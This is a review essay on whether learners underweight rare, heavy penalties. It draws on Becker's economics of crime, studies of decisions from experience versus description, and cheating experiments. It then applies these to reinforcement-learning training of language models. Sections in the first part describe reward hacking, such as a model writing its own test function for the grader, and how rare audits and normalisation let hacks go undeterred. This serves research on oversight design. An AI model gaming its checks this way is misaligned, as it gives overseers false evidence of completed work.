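# Do learners from experience underweight rare penalties? Evidence from people, crime and reinforcement learning

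## What a rare penalty is worth and how a learner finds out

An authority that wants people to keep a rule must decide how many violators to catch and how severely to punish them. Criminologists call these the certainty and severity of punishment. Their product is the expected penalty, or the average punishment per violation, and very different mixes can give the same product. Economists of crime have long asked whether the mix matters. Psychologists have found a reason to think it does: people who learn about a risk from experience often act as if its rare bad outcomes were less likely than they are. This behaviour is called underweighting, whatever its cause. If offenders underweight, a heavy fine that is rarely imposed will deter them less than the expected penalty suggests. The same worry now applies to language models, because developers train them by trial and error and can reliably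 check only part of what the models write.

Suppose a violation gains the violator 0.4 units each time. One authority catches 2% of violations and fines the violator 50 units, while another catches 20% and fines 5. The expected fine is the certainty of punishment, p, times its severity, F. Under both authorities p × F is 1, so a violation loses 0.6 units on average. Should the two deter equally well?

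### Becker's case for the rare, heavy fine

The standard answer is yes, and it goes back to *Crime and Punishment* by the economist Gary Becker (1974, a reprint of a 1968 article). In his model, a person commits an offence when it promises more utility than other uses of the same time and resources. A risk-neutral person cares about the average result and not the spread around it, so the only thing that matters about the penalty is its expected value, p × F. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, state that such a person violates the law if and only if the gain exceeds p × F. Since p × F is 1 in both regimes, a gain of 0.4 would lead to no violation in either, while a gain of 1.2 would lead to a violation in both.

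Becker then asked which mix society should choose. He wrote the social loss from crime as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × F × O

where O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term the social cost of the punishments. The coefficient b depends on the type of punishment. For prison it exceeds 1, because guards and buildings cost money on top of what the prisoner suffers. For a fine it is about zero, because somebody else receives what the offender pays.

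The authority could now cut p from 20% to 2% and raise F from 5 to 50. If offenders are risk neutral, O, the damage and the cost of punishment would all stay the same. Only C would fall, because the authority would need far fewer police and courts. The same argument applies to even lower values of p, as long as F rises to match. Becker concluded that, for such offenders, the loss is smallest with p "arbitrarily close to zero" and F high enough to keep pF at the level society wants.

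He did not think real offenders were like this, since he read their apparently stronger response to certainty as a taste for risk. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. Polinsky and Shavell add that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. Somebody with only 15 to lose faces an expected penalty of 0.3 in the 2% regime, which is less than the gain of 0.4, and will violate without making a mistake. Risk-averse offenders fear the heavy fine more, but the ones who still offend carry a large risk. Polinsky and Shavell count that risk as a loss to society, which can make a smaller, more frequent fine the better choice.

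None of this explains how an offender comes to know p and F. Becker wrote that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge, but penalties with the same product of p and F deter equally only if people's behaviour follows that product. Polinsky and Shavell treat imperfect knowledge of the odds as one of many extensions of the theory, but for a learner it is the central problem.

### What twenty violations teach

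Suppose a learner isn't told the odds and has to learn them by violating the rule 20 times. The chance of escaping the penalty every time is (1 − p)^20, which is 0.98^20 in the 2% regime and 0.8^20 in the 20% regime.

| Each violation gains 0.4 | 2% chance of a fine of 50 | 20% chance of a fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty per violation | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no fine in 20 violations | 67% | 1% |
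| Chance that 20 violations have paid off overall | 67% | 7% |
| Chance that the average penalty over 20 violations is below 1 | 67% | 41% |
| Violations needed before at least one fine is more likely than not | 35 | 4 |
| Variance of the penalty per violation | 49 | 4 |

Twenty violations earn a learner 8 in total. A single fine in the 2% regime is 50, so only learners who were never fined have made a profit. In the 20% regime a learner still makes a profit after one fine of 5, which is why the chance of a profit is 7% when the chance of never being fined is about 1%.

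The sample average is still unbiased. If a thousand learners each commit 20 violations under the 2% regime, about 668 record an average penalty of zero, 272 record 2.5, 53 record 5, and the remaining 7 record 7.5 or more. Those figures average out to 1, the true value. But no single learner can record 1, because after 20 violations the average moves in steps of 2.5. About two thirds of the learners therefore estimate the penalty at zero, and the rest estimate it at two and a half times its true value or more. If each learner then decides whether to carry on, most do.

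Counts of rare events are generally lopsided in this way. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives a milder example, in which 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source where the event has a probability of 0.1. The expected count is two, but 285 people see the event exactly twice, 392 see it less often and 323 see it more often. The skew grows as the event becomes rarer and the number of draws falls.

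The last row of the table measures the spread of the penalty. Becker gives the variance in a footnote as p(1 − p)F². If the expected penalty is held at c, so that F = c/p, the variance is c²(1 − p)/p. With c = 1, that is 0.98/0.02 = 49 in the 2% regime and 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the 20% regime. For an offender who knows the odds, the variance matters only through their attitude to risk. A learner has to estimate the average penalty from experience, and a higher variance also makes that estimate less precise. After 20 violations, its standard error is about 1.6 in the 2% regime and 0.45 in the 20% regime, while the loss the learner is trying to detect is 0.6. Getting the standard error down to half that loss takes roughly 545 violations at 2% and 45 at 20%.

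### Being told the odds and finding them out

Hertwig and colleagues call a choice a decision from description when the person has read the outcomes and their probabilities, and a decision from experience when the person knows them only through past encounters. In the simple version of Becker's model, the offender decides from description, while the learner with 20 violations decides from experience. Many real cases fall in between, such as a driver who has read the speeding fine on a sign but has to guess how often the camera works.

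People can choose differently between the same gambles depending on whether they read about them or learn from experience, a difference called the description–experience gap. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews experiments in which rare events get more influence than their probability warrants when people read about them and less when people sample them. *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (Erev, 2024) applies this gap to enforcement. If people reacted to fines as they do to described odds, rare, severe fines should work better than frequent, small ones with the same expected penalty. With feedback, the frequent, small fines work better, because most people come to behave as if the rare fine will not happen to them.

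### How training penalises a language model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a version for language models in which the trainer samples responses from the model, rates them, and uses the ratings to adjust the model. The policy is the rule that sets how likely each response is. In a language model, the weights are the policy. A complete sampled response is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward.

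A reward of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing what other attempts scored. Many current methods therefore sample a group of rollouts for the same prompt and give each one an advantage, which in its simplest form is its reward minus the group's mean. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

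Suppose a group contains four violations that earn 0.4 each and four honest rollouts that earn 0. The mean is 0.2, so each violation has an advantage of +0.2 and each honest rollout −0.2, and the update favours violating. Now suppose a check catches one violation and fines it 5. The mean drops to −0.425. The caught violation has an advantage of −4.175, each honest rollout +0.425, and each uncaught violation +0.825. The advantages of the four violations now sum to −1.7, but the three uncaught ones are reinforced more strongly than before.

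Training scores every rollout, so the score has to be quick and easy to produce. For code it may be a set of unit tests. For open-ended writing it is often a reward model, a second network that developers train on human preferences. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this score the proxy reward, and calls the more trusted score that stands for true quality the gold reward. A rollout that passes the quick check without doing the task is a hack. For example, in one coding environment used in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model could write its own test function, which the grader then ran. An audit is a reliable check that takes more resources, so it is run on only some of the rollouts. The audit rate takes the place of p, and the penalty for a caught hack takes the place of F.

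Wang and colleagues apply Becker's rule directly. They audit each rollout with probability p and call all combinations of p and F with the same product, p × F, an equal-expected-penalty line. Becker's model predicts equal deterrence along that line. The audit rates in their study range from 2% to 20%, the two rates used in the example above.

A policy gets many more tries than a person. Wang and colleagues train for 600 steps of 512 rollouts, or about 307,000 rollouts, so auditing 2% of them means roughly 6,000 audits. The resulting pushes all act on one set of weights. The policy is therefore closer to the average over the thousand learners, which was correct, than to the typical learner, who thought the fine was zero. So the skew that misleads people need not mislead a policy, at least while each push stays proportional to the penalty.

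### Why a learner may seem to ignore a fine

Three different causes can make a learner act as if a rare fine hardly existed, and they call for different remedies.

The learner may never have sampled the fine. This is true of two thirds of the learners in the 2% regime, and even perfect records of the same 20 observations would contain no fines. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, separate this sampling error, which they call statistical and not psychological, from errors in judging what one has seen and from the weight one then gives it. They attributed nearly all the apparent underweighting in Hertwig and colleagues' data to sampling error. The same arithmetic applies to training. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of term, (1 − τ)^N, for the chance that N rollouts contain none of a set of rare correct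 answers with total probability τ. For a group of eight violations, the chance that none is audited is 85% at an audit rate of 2% and 17% at a rate of 20%. Over a run with thousands of audits, though, some audits will fine a common violation, so sampling error can explain a weak update on one prompt much better than it can explain a policy that still violates at the end.

A learner may also have been fined, perhaps at exactly the true rate, and still give the fine little weight. Hertwig and Erev report that rare events have a reduced influence even after a hundred trials in which people saw the results of both options, which sampling error in the full record cannot explain. A leading hypothesis is that people rely on small samples, recalling only a few past outcomes when they choose. According to Erev, most such samples contain no rare event if the sample size k is below log(0.5)/log(1 −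 p), where p is the probability of the event. At p = 0.02, this holds for every k up to 34. A person with a long and accurate history of fines can therefore choose as though there had been none. Distinguishing this person from someone who was never fined requires their actual records, since the true probability could be the same for both.

The remaining possibility is that the signal is too noisy or too compressed to learn from. If it is too noisy, the fine is in the data and counts in full, but chance variation hides its effect. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that when rewards are zero except when some rare event occurs, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single rollout's contribution to the update, in any direction, is at most the square root of the event's probability. The paper is about rare successes, but the same algebra applies to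 the part of the reward that comes from a rare fine. The ratio is at most 0.14 when the chance of a fine is 2% and 0.45 when it is 20%, however large the fine. A learner can overcome this noise by averaging over more rollouts.

They do not fix compression, which happens when the training method shrinks large penalties before they reach the policy. Many methods use group normalisation, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li and colleagues prove that in a group of K rollouts, no advantage can then fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is about −2.5 for eight rollouts. In the group with four violations and one audit, the caught violation has an advantage of −2.46 with a fine of 5 and −2.47 with a fine of 50. A trainer who audits a tenth as often and fines ten times as much therefore keeps p × F at 1 but loses most of the deterrent.

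## People choosing between gambles they have sampled

A laboratory gamble can stand in for a rule with a rare fine. One button always brings a small loss, like the burden of following the rule, while the other usually brings no loss but occasionally a large one. The experimenter knows the true odds and can record every outcome a participant sees, and so can distinguish people who never saw the large loss from those who saw it and still took the risk.

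### Repeated choices and free samples

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, gave people two buttons and no information about what they paid. Each press drew an outcome at random, and participants saw it before choosing again. In one problem, participants always lost 3 with the first button, while with the second they lost 32 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise. The second button was slightly worse on average, with a loss of 3.2 per press, but people preferred it. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, reports that they chose it 60% of the time, averaged over 48 participants and 400 trials.

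People may treat a gamble differently when they play it hundreds of times than when they play it once, so either experience or repetition could have produced this result. To remove the repetition, Hertwig and colleagues let people sample the gambles before making a single choice. They gave six of the same problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. For each problem, 25 students read the odds and another 25 learned them by sampling. The samplers could press either button as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, and then made one choice for money.

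The table shows how many people chose the option containing the rare outcome. The last column gives the share of choices in Barron and Erev's repeated version.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Read the odds | Sampled, then chose once | Chose repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing (bad) | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (good) | 64% | 44% | 51% |
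| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 (bad) | 36% | 72% | 60% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing (good) | 72% | 44% | 40% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 (good) | 48% | 20% | 28% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (good) | 64% | 12% | 30% |

Sampling made an option more popular when its rare outcome was bad and less popular when its rare outcome was good. The readers and the samplers differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference in the second row was not statistically significant. Twice as many samplers as readers chose the 10% chance of losing 32, the gamble that most resembles a rare fine. The samplers' choices correlated at 0.93 with those of Barron and Erev's participants, so the effect doesn't require repeated choices.

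### How much comes from missing the rare outcome

The samplers stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with a possible loss of 32, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the loss in fewer than one in ten draws, and all 12 took the gamble. Six of the other 13 took it, or 46%, which isn't far above the 36% among people who read the odds. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that samplers took the gamble more often than readers mainly because many samplers hadn't encountered the loss.

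Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), tested this on a far larger scale. They gathered 80 sets of raw data, in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling and 2,208 people made about 31,000 choices from descriptions. On their simpler measure, the two groups differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points, in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had found. In 36% of the trials where people sampled freely, they never saw at least one possible outcome.

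People may stop sampling early because small samples exaggerate the difference between options, which often makes the choice look easy. Among people who sampled freely, the median difference between the averages they had seen was about 40%, while the described options differed by 19%.

The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and about 7.5 when both were risky. On the simpler measure, it nearly disappeared when both were risky. Wulff and colleagues suggest that when both options contain rare outcomes, their effects may cancel out. With one certain option, the gap widened as the rare outcome became rarer. Keeping a rule with a known downside is a certain option, and breaking it at the risk of a rare fine is a risky one, so the 20-point figure is probably the better guide to that choice.

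Experimenters have tried to remove sampling error by making people draw large samples, arranging the draws to match the true odds, or describing to one person exactly what another had seen. Wulff and colleagues put the average gap in these studies at 14.8 points, with individual results from 3.5 to 26.1. Because these studies mostly include an option with a certain outcome, the 20-point gap for such choices is a fairer comparison than the overall 9.7. This comparison suggests that controlling the sample reduces the gap but doesn't remove it.

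Some of these methods have side effects, so Wulff and colleagues also searched their data for trials in which people had happened to see frequencies within a tenth of the true values. They found 3,681. Six problems had enough of these trials to examine separately, and a gap remained in five of them.

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested the remaining explanations separately in one experiment with 198 people. Each gamble was a deck of cards whose colours stood for its two outcomes. One group read the percentage of each colour. Another group turned over all 40 cards one at a time, knew these were the whole deck, and could see a record of them all on the screen while choosing. These two groups had the same information, so any difference in their choices would come from how the likelihoods were represented.

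Other groups each did the card-turning task with one feature changed. Some did it without the record, which tested the effect of memory. Others had the record but were not told that the 40 cards were the entire deck, which tested their attitude to ambiguity, meaning odds that they could not be sure of. Others saw 18 cards, which tested sampling bias, because no sample of 18 could match the proportions in the deck exactly.

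Cubitt and colleagues scored each person by the share of their choices that fitted overweighting of rare outcomes. Readers scored 9.35 points higher than all the card-turning groups together, close to the 9.7-point gap in the meta-analysis. When only one factor changed at a time, only under-representation of the rare outcome in the sample had a significant effect. People who saw the whole deck but had no record also scored lower than readers, by slightly more than 9.7 points, but not significantly so. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

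The gap is probably smaller for people who have seen a rare outcome at its true rate, and could be anywhere from almost zero to about 15 points. This applies to people who sample first and then choose once. Neither study settles what happens when people choose repeatedly and receive the outcome of each choice.

### Whether the remaining gap is underweighting

A gap between readers and samplers doesn't prove that samplers underweight anything. Cubitt and colleagues used a standard model in which a gamble that pays x with probability p, and a smaller amount y otherwise, has the value

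w(p) × u(x) + (1 − w(p)) × u(y)

where u is the utility of an amount and w(p) is the weight that the better outcome receives. If w(p) equals p, the person weights the odds correctly. If a rare outcome's weight is greater than its probability, the person overweights it.

In every group whose sample matched the deck, people generally overweighted rare outcomes. Without the on-screen record, they overweighted rare prizes less than readers did. When samples under-represented the rare outcome, the weights fell to roughly the true probabilities, which hid the overweighting. However, the gambles offered gains of up to £16 and the worst result was to win nothing, so the experiment did not test a rare loss comparable to a heavy fine.

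Other estimates are mixed. Among the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting after experience, 14 found overweighting, and a few fell in between. The methods vary widely, and the estimates also depend on whether weighting is measured against the true probability or the frequency a person saw. Someone who ignores a loss they never saw underweights it relative to its true probability, but not relative to its frequency in their sample.

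People's choices follow the outcomes they sampled quite closely. They chose the option with the better sample average 89% of the time when the sample had missed a possible outcome, and 66% of the time when it had included every outcome. People who read descriptions of the gambles instead chose the option with the better expected value only 55% of the time. Comparing sample averages would produce much of the samplers' behaviour without any distortion of probabilities.

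Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, object that people learn less from even a perfectly representative sample than from a stated probability. Suppose someone samples the gamble with a possible loss of 32 ten times and sees the loss once. The gamble is better on average than losing 3 for sure if the true probability of the loss is below 3/32, or 9.4%. Someone who knows that the probability is 10% can rule this out, but the sampler can't. If every probability seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 28% chance that the true one is below 9.4%.

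Klingebiel and Zhu added a group who read a record of a sample, to separate this uncertainty from experience. This group gave small probabilities less weight than people who read the exact odds, and people who drew the sample themselves gave them less weight still. So both having to infer the odds and drawing the sample contribute to the gap.

This is a good reason not to call every difference between readers and samplers a bias, but it doesn't show that gambling on the loss of 32 is rational. With the same starting assumption, the sampler's best estimate of the loss probability is 2/12, or about 17%, and the expected loss is 5.3. A risk-neutral person should therefore accept the sure loss of 3, and would prefer the gamble only if they assumed from the start that big losses are rare.

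Readers and samplers can also differ in whether they know that the loss exists, because a sampler may never have met it. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* (Hadar and Fox, 2009) points out that the usual comparison therefore changes what people know as well as how they learn it. According to *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014), telling samplers which payoffs are possible reduces the underweighting, though perhaps not when people choose repeatedly and see the results of both options.

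Even the layout of a description affects how people weight rare outcomes. De Palma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to overweight an unlikely prize when they read that they would win $150 if a 12-sided die landed on 1 or 2. When they instead read a table with a separate line for each face of the die, their choices resembled decisions from experience, although they had sampled nothing. Ten of the table's twelve lines show no prize, which directs attention to the common outcome much as a sequence of draws does.

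People who sample gambles seem to know roughly how often the rare event occurred. Hertwig and Erev report that people's estimates of its frequency are accurate or slightly too high, and Fox and Hadar found a correlation of 0.97 between the frequencies people had experienced and the probabilities they later judged. A person can therefore judge the frequency of a loss about right and still choose as if it were rarer, and a survey of beliefs would not reveal this.

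### Choosing from a few recalled outcomes

Reliance on small samples offers one explanation of how judgments and choices come apart. As an algorithm, it has three steps:

1. Recall k past outcomes of each option at random.
2. Average the recalled outcomes of each option.
3. Choose the option with the better average, or pick at random if they are equal.

Suppose one option always brings a loss of 1 and the other has a 1-in-20 chance of a loss of 20, so both lose 1 on average. With k = 5, there is a 77% chance (0.95^5) that none of the recalled outcomes is the loss of 20. The gamble then appears to lose nothing, and the person takes it. If one of the five is the loss of 20, the gamble appears to lose 4 per round, and the person avoids it. Even someone with a complete and accurate history would gamble 77% of the time if they recalled only five outcomes from it. Recalling ten would lower this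 to 60%.

Erev describes an experiment with exactly these options. Participants read the odds and made their first choices without seeing any results. At this stage they were almost evenly split, with 51% choosing the sure loss. They then saw what both options had paid after every choice, and after five such trials 65% chose the gamble. By then about 77% of participants would not yet have seen the loss of 20, so the speed of the reversal fits unrepresentative sampling as well as it fits selective recall. The reversal does show that a few trials without the loss can outweigh a written warning that states its probability.

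The first preference also depends on the problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, which Erev uses for comparison, people imagined choosing between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, and only 20% took the gamble. Described losses therefore deter people strongly in some problems and hardly at all in others, and the reversal is larger when they deter more.

Barron and Erev's problems provide a rough test of the algorithm. For the six rows of the table above, recalling five outcomes of each option implies choice rates of 74%, 54%, 59%, 26%, 41% and 22%. The actual rates in repeated choice were 63%, 51%, 60%, 40%, 28% and 30%. Without any adjustment to fit the data, the algorithm correctly predicts the more popular option in all six problems and misses the rate by about eight points on average. Its predicted rate for the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32 is almost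 exactly right.

Other rules can fit people's choices nearly as well. Blavatskyy shows that majority choices also fit a preference for whichever option is more likely to give the better result on a single round, regardless of the size of the difference. A 10% chance of losing 32 gives a better result than a sure loss of 3 in nine rounds out of ten, so this rule chooses the gamble. In the second problem, each option is equally likely to give the better result, so the rule predicts indifference, and people split 51% to 49%. De Palma and colleagues describe some direct evidence that people tally rounds in this way. People who switched back and forth between options while sampling tended to choose the one that won most rounds, and they showed a larger gap than people who sampled one option at length before trying the other.

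The evidence that people rely on small samples goes beyond these six problems. Hertwig and Erev report on a competition in which research teams predicted choices in 60 new problems for each way of learning the odds. In the two contests based on experience, all the leading models assumed that people recall about five experiences with each option. Their success at predicting choices makes this algorithm a serious account of behaviour, though it doesn't prove that people literally retrieve five memories.

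### What people do after a loss

When people decide for themselves when to stop drawing, their later draws predict their choices better than their earlier ones. This is more likely because they stop once a run of outcomes has made up their minds than because older experiences fade. In Hertwig and colleagues' data, the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. Wulff and colleagues found the same tendency in the larger collection, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Fading memory, the obvious reason for using few experiences, should have given recent outcomes extra influence in both cases.

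Repeated choices provide stronger evidence against simple forgetting. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) found a pattern they called the wavy recency effect. In data that Erev reproduces, 128 people chose 100 times between a certain zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. Their tendency to choose the option that this outcome favoured was lowest three trials after it occurred and highest 11 to 16 trials after it. So after a rare loss, people soon became unusually willing to risk another, and they were most cautious much later. If they had mainly used their latest experiences, they would have been most cautious just after the loss and then gradually relaxed.

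Plonsky and colleagues suggest that people look for patterns. Before each choice, people recall earlier trials that followed a similar run of outcomes and choose what would have worked best in them. Erev gives the example of a choice between an option that always gives zero and a gamble that loses 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise wins 1. Suppose a person has reached trial 64 and compares runs of three outcomes. If the last three were all wins, about 44 earlier trials followed the same run. If one of the three was a loss, only about five did. A set that small is likely to contain no loss, so the chance that it favours the gamble is about 60%, compared with about 50% for the larger set. Once the loss is no longer among the last three outcomes, the person draws on the larger set again, which now includes the new loss.

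This way of learning is reasonable when events follow a pattern. If an option repeatedly pays −1, −1, −1 and then +2, it makes sense to choose it after three losses, even though its average is negative. But when outcomes are independent, the same habit makes people ignore most of what they know.

The hot stove effect works in the opposite direction. Denrell and March (2001) described how a learner who has a bad early experience with an option avoids it, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the impression. This can happen in the choice between the sure cost of 1 and the 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 if people see only the results of the option they choose. A learner might try the gamble until the first loss and then compare averages. If the loss comes on the second try, the gamble appears to cost 10 per round, ten times its true average, so the learner switches to the sure cost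 and learns nothing more about the gamble.

The first loss comes within 19 tries for 62% of such learners, and all of them stop choosing the gamble while overestimating its cost. The others, who have been lucky, continue, and their later losses bring their estimates closer to the truth. Further experience therefore tends to correct underestimates of the gamble's danger, but overestimates persist because people no longer see the outcomes of the option they avoid. The effect disappears if they continue to see what that option would have paid.

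In Barron and Erev's experiment, people saw only the results of their own choices, so the hot stove effect could have discouraged them from gambling. They still chose the 10% chance of losing 32 most of the time. Showing people the results of an option they have stopped choosing should make them take even more risk, and it did in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015). In that study, 89 students chose 200 times between a safe area and a risky area of a grid, each with 130 cells. A cell in the risky area cost 1 penny, except for a 1-in-200 chance of costing 200. A cell in the safe area nearly always cost 2. The average costs were about equal, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout.

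Some students saw only their own results. Others also saw the result of one random cell in each area on every second trial, and they took the risky option 39% more often. A third group saw a tally of all 130 cells in each area and took it 34% more often. Over the session, those tallies would have included about 65 losses of 200 pennies, which is roughly the true rate. The students in this group had also read the true odds, but they still took the risky option more often than students who saw only their own results. In a comparison problem where the risky area cost 3 pennies half the time, the extra information made almost no difference. Yechiam and colleagues conclude that people respond to how often an option does better, and each tally showed again that the risky cells nearly always did.

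## Laboratory rule-breaking under frequent small fines and rare large ones

In those experiments, pressing the risky button was a gamble that broke no rule and involved no dishonesty. In a cheating experiment, participants can earn more by making false reports, but the experimenter checks some reports and fines participants for any that prove false. The experimenter can vary the inspection rate and the fine while keeping the expected fine constant, to see which combination results in less cheating.

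### Equal expected fines in a repeated cheating task

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies of this kind, in which 816 students and online participants each faced the same temptation many times. The American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021) describes two stages. In the first, participants could report false results for extra money and nobody checked. In the second, the experimenters announced that they would check a random sample of answers and fine every false one they found. One group faced frequent checks with small fines, and another faced rare checks with large fines and the same expected value.

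Frequent small fines reduced cheating more than rare large ones. The difference was largest among people who had cheated most when nobody was checking, partly because people who never cheat can't cheat less under either policy. People who cheat often also experience the policy's consequences more often, so they have more chances to learn from them.

Two other results give more evidence about the cause. Teodorescu and colleagues announced the size of the fine in advance to strengthen the deterrent, and frequent inspection still worked better. The advantage of frequent inspection was larger when inspections were rarer overall, and it disappeared when both policies had moderate inspection rates.

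### Why knowing the fine did not help

Participants who knew the fine still had to guess how often they would pay it. They might have taken a large fine as a sign of a strict authority that inspects often, or of a stingy one that hardly inspects at all. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured such guesses in a game where 225 people decided whether to take 1,500 points meant for a charity. They could see the penalty, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection, which another participant had set at between 25% and 85%. When participants chose the penalties themselves, heavier penalties came with higher detection rates, but the potential takers' guesses were on average the same whatever the penalty.

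This can't explain why the announcement failed. If people's guess about p stays the same while F rises, the expected penalty rises too, so the larger fine should deter them more. Suppose somebody gains 0.4 from each violation, knows that the fine is 50, and initially thinks every inspection rate is equally likely. After n rounds without an inspection, their best estimate of the rate is 1/(n + 2). Violating looks worthwhile only after 124 such rounds, compared with 11 if the fine is 5. For a person who reasons like this, announcing the fines should make the rare, heavy one a much stronger deterrent than the frequent, small one.

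Reliance on small samples removes this advantage, because the size of the fine matters only if a remembered violation led to one. Suppose the same person recalls five past violations, which earned 2 in total. If none of them led to a fine, violating looks profitable however large the announced fine is. If at least one did, a fine of 5 is enough to outweigh the gains, so raising it to 50 changes nothing. This person therefore violates 90% of the time when the inspection rate is 2% and 33% of the time when it is 20%.

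An announcement could still affect the first few choices. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* suggests that describing a rare event brings to mind past experiences of similar events, which gives the event extra weight at first. Once people have experience with the task itself, that experience resembles the current choice more closely, and it contains few fines.

The same example shows why the advantage of frequent inspection should fade at moderate rates. With the expected fine held at 1, the person who recalls five violations breaks the rule 59% of the time when the inspection rate is 10%, 8% of the time at 40% and 9% at 60%. At the two higher rates, nearly every set of five memories contains a fine, so inspecting more often makes little difference. The fines are also smaller, and by 60% a single one no longer cancels the gains from five violations. But when authorities inspect less than 10%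 of violations, raising the rate by a few percentage points is enough to cut violations drastically, according to the American Technion Society.

Sampling error could produce the same pattern, because some participants may never be fined when inspections are rare. A lower violation rate under frequent inspection therefore doesn't show that people experienced the rare fine and underweighted it.

Going unchecked can also encourage cheating for sensible reasons. In the repeated cheating game in *Breaking bad* (Hakimov and Kajackaite, 2024), some participants didn't know whether anyone was checking. Those who went several rounds without a check began to cheat more. For them, a run of unchecked rounds was evidence that there were no checks.

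### Stated odds and a fine that nearly always arrives

In *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020), groups of four played 60 rounds in which each person chose between a responsible and a reckless option. The reckless option had a 98% chance of gaining 1 point and a 2% chance of losing 60, for an average loss of 0.22 points. Participants read all the payoffs and odds, and after each round they saw the results of both options.

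In one version, the responsible option always gave zero points, whatever the others did, and the reckless option gave less on average. People chose the responsible option only 9% of the time. In another version, each reckless choice also brought a certain fine of 1.2 points, and people chose responsibly 85% of the time. The fine increased the average loss from recklessness as well as the frequency of losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

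A further version comes closer to separating them. The reckless option cost an extra 1.2 points in 95% of rounds but brought a bonus of 24 in the other 5%. Its average result was then −0.16, slightly better than with no enforcement at all. People still chose responsibly 60% of the time, even though the responsible option in this version carried a 2% risk of losing 60 whenever anyone else was reckless, which made it worse on average than joining in. A frequent small fine can thus change behaviour even when it adds no expected penalty, provided that rounds without the fine are rare. The model in which people recall five past rounds predicts a rate of 78%, which is too high, but it predicts exactly the observed 9% for the version with the safe responsible option.

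### A learner that samples its past

If people learn in this way, an enforcer with few resources might do best to concentrate on the first violations. Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, tested this on simulated learners before trying it on people. Their sampling-and-weighting learner chooses as follows on trial t of T:

1. With probability ε^((t − 1)/(t + T^δ)), it explores by choosing at random. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and T = 200, the probability is 100% on the first trial, 42% on the tenth and 14% on the hundredth.
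2. Otherwise, it draws between one and nine past trials. The first is always the latest trial, and the rest come at random from the whole history.
3. It averages each option's payoff over this sample, and separately over the full history.
4. It gives the sample average a weight of 0.75 and the full average a weight of 0.25, and chooses the option with the higher total.

The learner always keeps its full history, but that history often has too little weight to change its choice. Suppose breaking a rule saves 2 points and carries a 10% chance of a 30-point fine, for an average loss of 1 point. A learner whose full record matches that average recalls five violations, none of which led to a fine. With a weight of 0.25 on the full record and 0.75 on the recalled sample, it values violating at 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 2 = 1.25 and violates again. It would obey after recalling this sample only if the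 full record had more than two thirds of the weight.

In the main simulation, four learners made 200 choices each. Breaking the rule saved a learner 2 points, a fine took away 3, and the enforcer could impose at most 200 fines. Under one policy, the enforcer spread the fines out by fining one violator per round. Under the other, it fined every violation until the fines ran out. The learners broke the rule 79% of the time under the first policy and 10% under the second. Random exploration alone would account for about nine of those ten percentage points.

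The early policy works only if the fines don't run out before people have learned to comply. With 20 fines in total, violations fell from 89% to 83%, but with 60 they fell to 32%.

Erev and colleagues then varied the chance of detecting each violation and adjusted the fine so that the two always multiplied to 3.

| Chance of detection | Fine | Violations when the enforcer fines early violations | Violations when the enforcer fines at most one per round |
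|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 54% | 60% |
| 30% | 10 | 29% | 62% |
| 70% | 4.3 | 16% | 77% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 11% | 80% |

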